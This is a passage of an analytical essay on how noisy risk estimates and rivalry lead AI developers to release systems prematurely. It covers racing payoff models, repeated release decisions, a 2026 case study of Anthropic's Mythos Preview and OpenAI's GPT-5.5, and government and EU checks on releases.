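If there is no rival, the condition is the same but without the rival's risk. Suppose that a developer acting alone would accept a 1% risk. If it is sure that a rival is about to release a system with a 5% risk, it will accept 6%. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will release its system, and that otherwise nobody will release one, it will accept 3.5%.

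We can apply these thresholds to the earlier example, in which five developers judge a system with a true risk of 10% and σ is 1. The chance that at least one of them releases it was 4.1% with a threshold of 1%, but it rises to 51% at 3.5% and 82% at 6%. Noise and rivalry therefore reinforce each other, because rivalry raises the threshold and a smaller underestimate of the risk is then enough to lead to a release.

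Noise also affects how developers compare themselves with their rivals. Suppose that N developers are in fact equally safe, and that each estimates everybody's risk, including its own, with independent errors. Each then has a 1/N chance of concluding that it is the safest, and the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^N

This figure is 75% for two developers and 67% for five. It doesn't depend on σ, because better tests make the imagined difference smaller but no less common, and if D is large enough, a small difference suffices. Developers probably also tend to trust their own methods, which would raise these figures.

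The trigger depends heavily on how much the follower gets. If the two players shared the value equally, the trigger would be infinitely high and neither would have a reason to hurry. AI companies sell comparable AI systems within weeks of one another, so second place is clearly worth something in their race. The model better fits a future system that its developers expect to be decisive.

### Would the rival really go ahead?

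Comparing the leader with the follower makes sense only if somebody is bound to deploy. *Strategic Preemption* acknowledges a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which players choose whether to race, and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI would exceed the first mover's gain. The paper responds that the actual race has already begun.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, disagreed. They pointed out that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, that staff still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that many frontier models had public weights. Their argument is mainly about nations, and it starts from the view that racing is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They then revise the payoffs:

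| Your payoff if | Advocates of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 |
| Only you race | 4 | 3 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The payoff when both sides race falls because haste increases dangers that better alignment techniques would not remove, including preventive war and the misuse of AI. The payoff for racing alone falls because a short lead may not bring dominance. A rival that is behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centre.

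Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly true, but with these payoffs racing never does worse than restraint. It does equally well if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on the further claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. They expect this partly because racing convinces the rival that it must race too, and partly because a country that holds back can offer enforceable agreements or, more riskily, threaten to sabotage the rival's project. They take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race.

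The payoffs are meant only to rank the outcomes, but treating them as quantities gives a rough idea of how much influence a developer needs over its rivals. Suppose a single rival always answers racing with racing. Racing then earns 1, while restraint earns 3 if the rival reciprocates and 0 if it doesn't, so restraint is better if the rival reciprocates more than a third of the time. With four rivals who decide independently and must all reciprocate, each has to do so at least 76% of the time. Restraint is therefore easier to justify between two governments that can monitor each other than among five companies. With more actors, it is more likely that at least one will race, which is also why the curse grows with N.

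### Deciding when to release

Developers usually decide repeatedly whether to release a system yet, and they can make it safer between decisions. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that the probability of catastrophe after a time τ of safety research is e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning, so equal periods of research cut the risk by the same factor.

The most optimistic estimate then determines when the system is released. Suppose that research halves the risk every six months, that σ is 1, and that each of five developers releases the system as soon as its own estimate falls below 1%. If each developer's error stays the same over time, the release comes too early unless all five are too pessimistic, which happens in 1 of 32 cases. The system typically comes out about ten months early, with a true risk of 3.0%, or about thirteen months early with twelve developers, with a true risk of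 4.7%. These are also the risks at which a single decision had an even chance of going wrong.

A premature release is therefore far more likely than in the one-shot model, but usually less dangerous than releasing the 10% system would have been. The size of the largest error now determines how premature the release is. The six-month halving time is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that all the developers learn at the same speed.

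If the errors change from one assessment to the next, repeating the assessments makes a very low estimate more likely. Five developers who each assess a system four times, while its true risk stays at 10%, are equivalent to twenty developers who each assess it once. The chance that at least one estimate falls below 1% rises from 4.1% to 15%.

Racing can also raise the true risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability. Under the exponential formula, if the full time for research would cut the risk to 1%, half that time would cut it only to 10%. They add that testing for danger is of little use to a developer that can't stop when the tests go badly; the same is true of setting a risk threshold.

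### The case of Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic held back its best model while a competitor released one of roughly similar ability. Anthropic put an early version of its model, Claude Mythos Preview, into wide internal use on 24 February. For the first time, it had arranged a 24-hour review beforehand to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not release it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including its competitor Google, and says more than 40 other organisations responsible for critical software also received access.

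The reason was a jump in the model's cyber abilities. Anthropic wrote in the system card, the safety document published with the model, that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It wanted defenders to use these abilities before attackers could. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's statement that it had no plans for a general release, but eventually hoped to make models of this class widely available once it had better safeguards.

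Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low and stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to hold the model back, so its decision to do so was not the result of a risk estimate crossing a threshold. Anthropic was more worried about the industry, and found it "alarming" that the world seemed to be heading for superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later, on 23 April, with what it called its strongest safeguards to date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) rates the model's cyber capability as "High" but below "Critical". The "Critical" level includes developing working attacks on many well-defended real systems without human intervention.

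How similar the two models were depends on the test. In February, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It later found that both models were well above that trend. According to OpenAI's card, AISI also judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model so far on narrow cyber tasks, although its lead was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with three in ten for the best result on record. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded four times in total, there would be a 29% chance that a given one had at least three of the successes.

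The companies' own accounts differ more on the ability that had worried Anthropic. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 days to attack widely used, well-defended software. The model found credible flaws but did not turn any of them into a complete working attack. The two companies ran different tests, so this comparison is also rough, but Mythos Preview may well have been the more dangerous model to release without restrictions.

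Safeguards probably explain most of the difference between the two decisions. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a more capable model in two forms. It made Claude Fable 5 generally available with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and gave Claude Mythos 5, without those safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. OpenAI already had much the same policy in April, with fewer restrictions for security professionals who applied for access than for the public.

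Noise surely affected both assessments. Anthropic admitted that late in its evaluation it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities, and that its conclusions increasingly rested on subjective judgment. But the companies were assessing different models with different protections, so we can learn almost nothing about σ from their decisions. They may also have had different thresholds, and neither company expressed its threshold as a probability. Companies are unlikely to cite competition in their documents as a reason for release. Still, Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales while OpenAI sold a rival model, which is hard to reconcile with a race in which only the winner gains anything.

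The case also shows that a developer can judge internal use, access for partners and general availability separately, since they carry different risks, rather than making a single yes-or-no decision about release. In the model, restraint achieves nothing once somebody else goes ahead, but Anthropic's restraint was useful even though OpenAI released GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, because defenders had time to use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws.

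A developer can also hold back for too little reason. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi compares the decision to hold back with OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI's caution was reasonable at the time because it did not know what effects the model would have.

### Outside checks

The formulas assume that nobody can stop a developer that wants to go ahead. Armstrong argued in 2016 that society often stops such actors, or at least limits the damage, because its institutions have adapted to past problems. Society can even benefit from people who are too optimistic. Most new businesses rest on ideas that most people think are worthless, and most fail, but a market economy needs people to try.

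Institutions are much less useful against a danger they were not built for. Armstrong's example of a rare extreme risk is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. When critics challenged it, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, which are normal safeguards for science but poorly suited to a possible pandemic. Armstrong's example of weak regulation is leaded petrol, which governments in the 1920s were not equipped to stop. With new technologies, Armstrong worried more about large companies than small ones, because a large company can reach so many people at once that regulators may be unable to withdraw a popular but harmful product.

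In June 2026 the American government showed that it could reverse a release within days. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. The order covered those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to a company statement (quoted in LBC, 2026). To comply, Anthropic disabled the models for every customer. Officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The government withdrew the order on 30 June, after the Commerce Department had reviewed the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

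If the report about the safeguards is right, this was the kind of later check that the model leaves out. A developer judged its system safe enough, then somebody else found a possible mistake and intervened. Nothing public shows whether the danger was serious or whether 18 days were enough to remove it. The intervention came after release, so it would have been too late to prevent harm in the first three days. It worked because the AI models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, whereas an order can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

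The order applied to only one company. Anthropic objected that competitors' models showed a similar ability to find minor flaws in software. A check like this does little to reduce the group's overall risk unless it covers every developer. In the earlier example of five developers and a gap of 1, a review that stops nine in ten wrongful releases lowers the chance of at least one wrongful release from 58% to under 8% if it covers all five developers, but only to 51% if it covers one.

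The government has also acted before a release. When OpenAI showed it the plans for GPT-5.6, officials asked for a limited preview first. OpenAI agreed, and began with a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. The general launch followed on 9 July, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Such requests come closer to the negotiations that Armstrong expects to counter the curse, because they add a second judgment before the public gets access. But OpenAI described this as a request, and a developer that is confident enough, or afraid enough of its rivals, might refuse one.

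Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the June order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and they don't address a system that would be dangerous in anyone's hands. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing such systems. Since August 2025, it has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but the Act does not require providers of these models to get its approval before release. Each developer therefore still makes the first decision to release, and the law mainly affects how carefully it decides and what happens afterwards.
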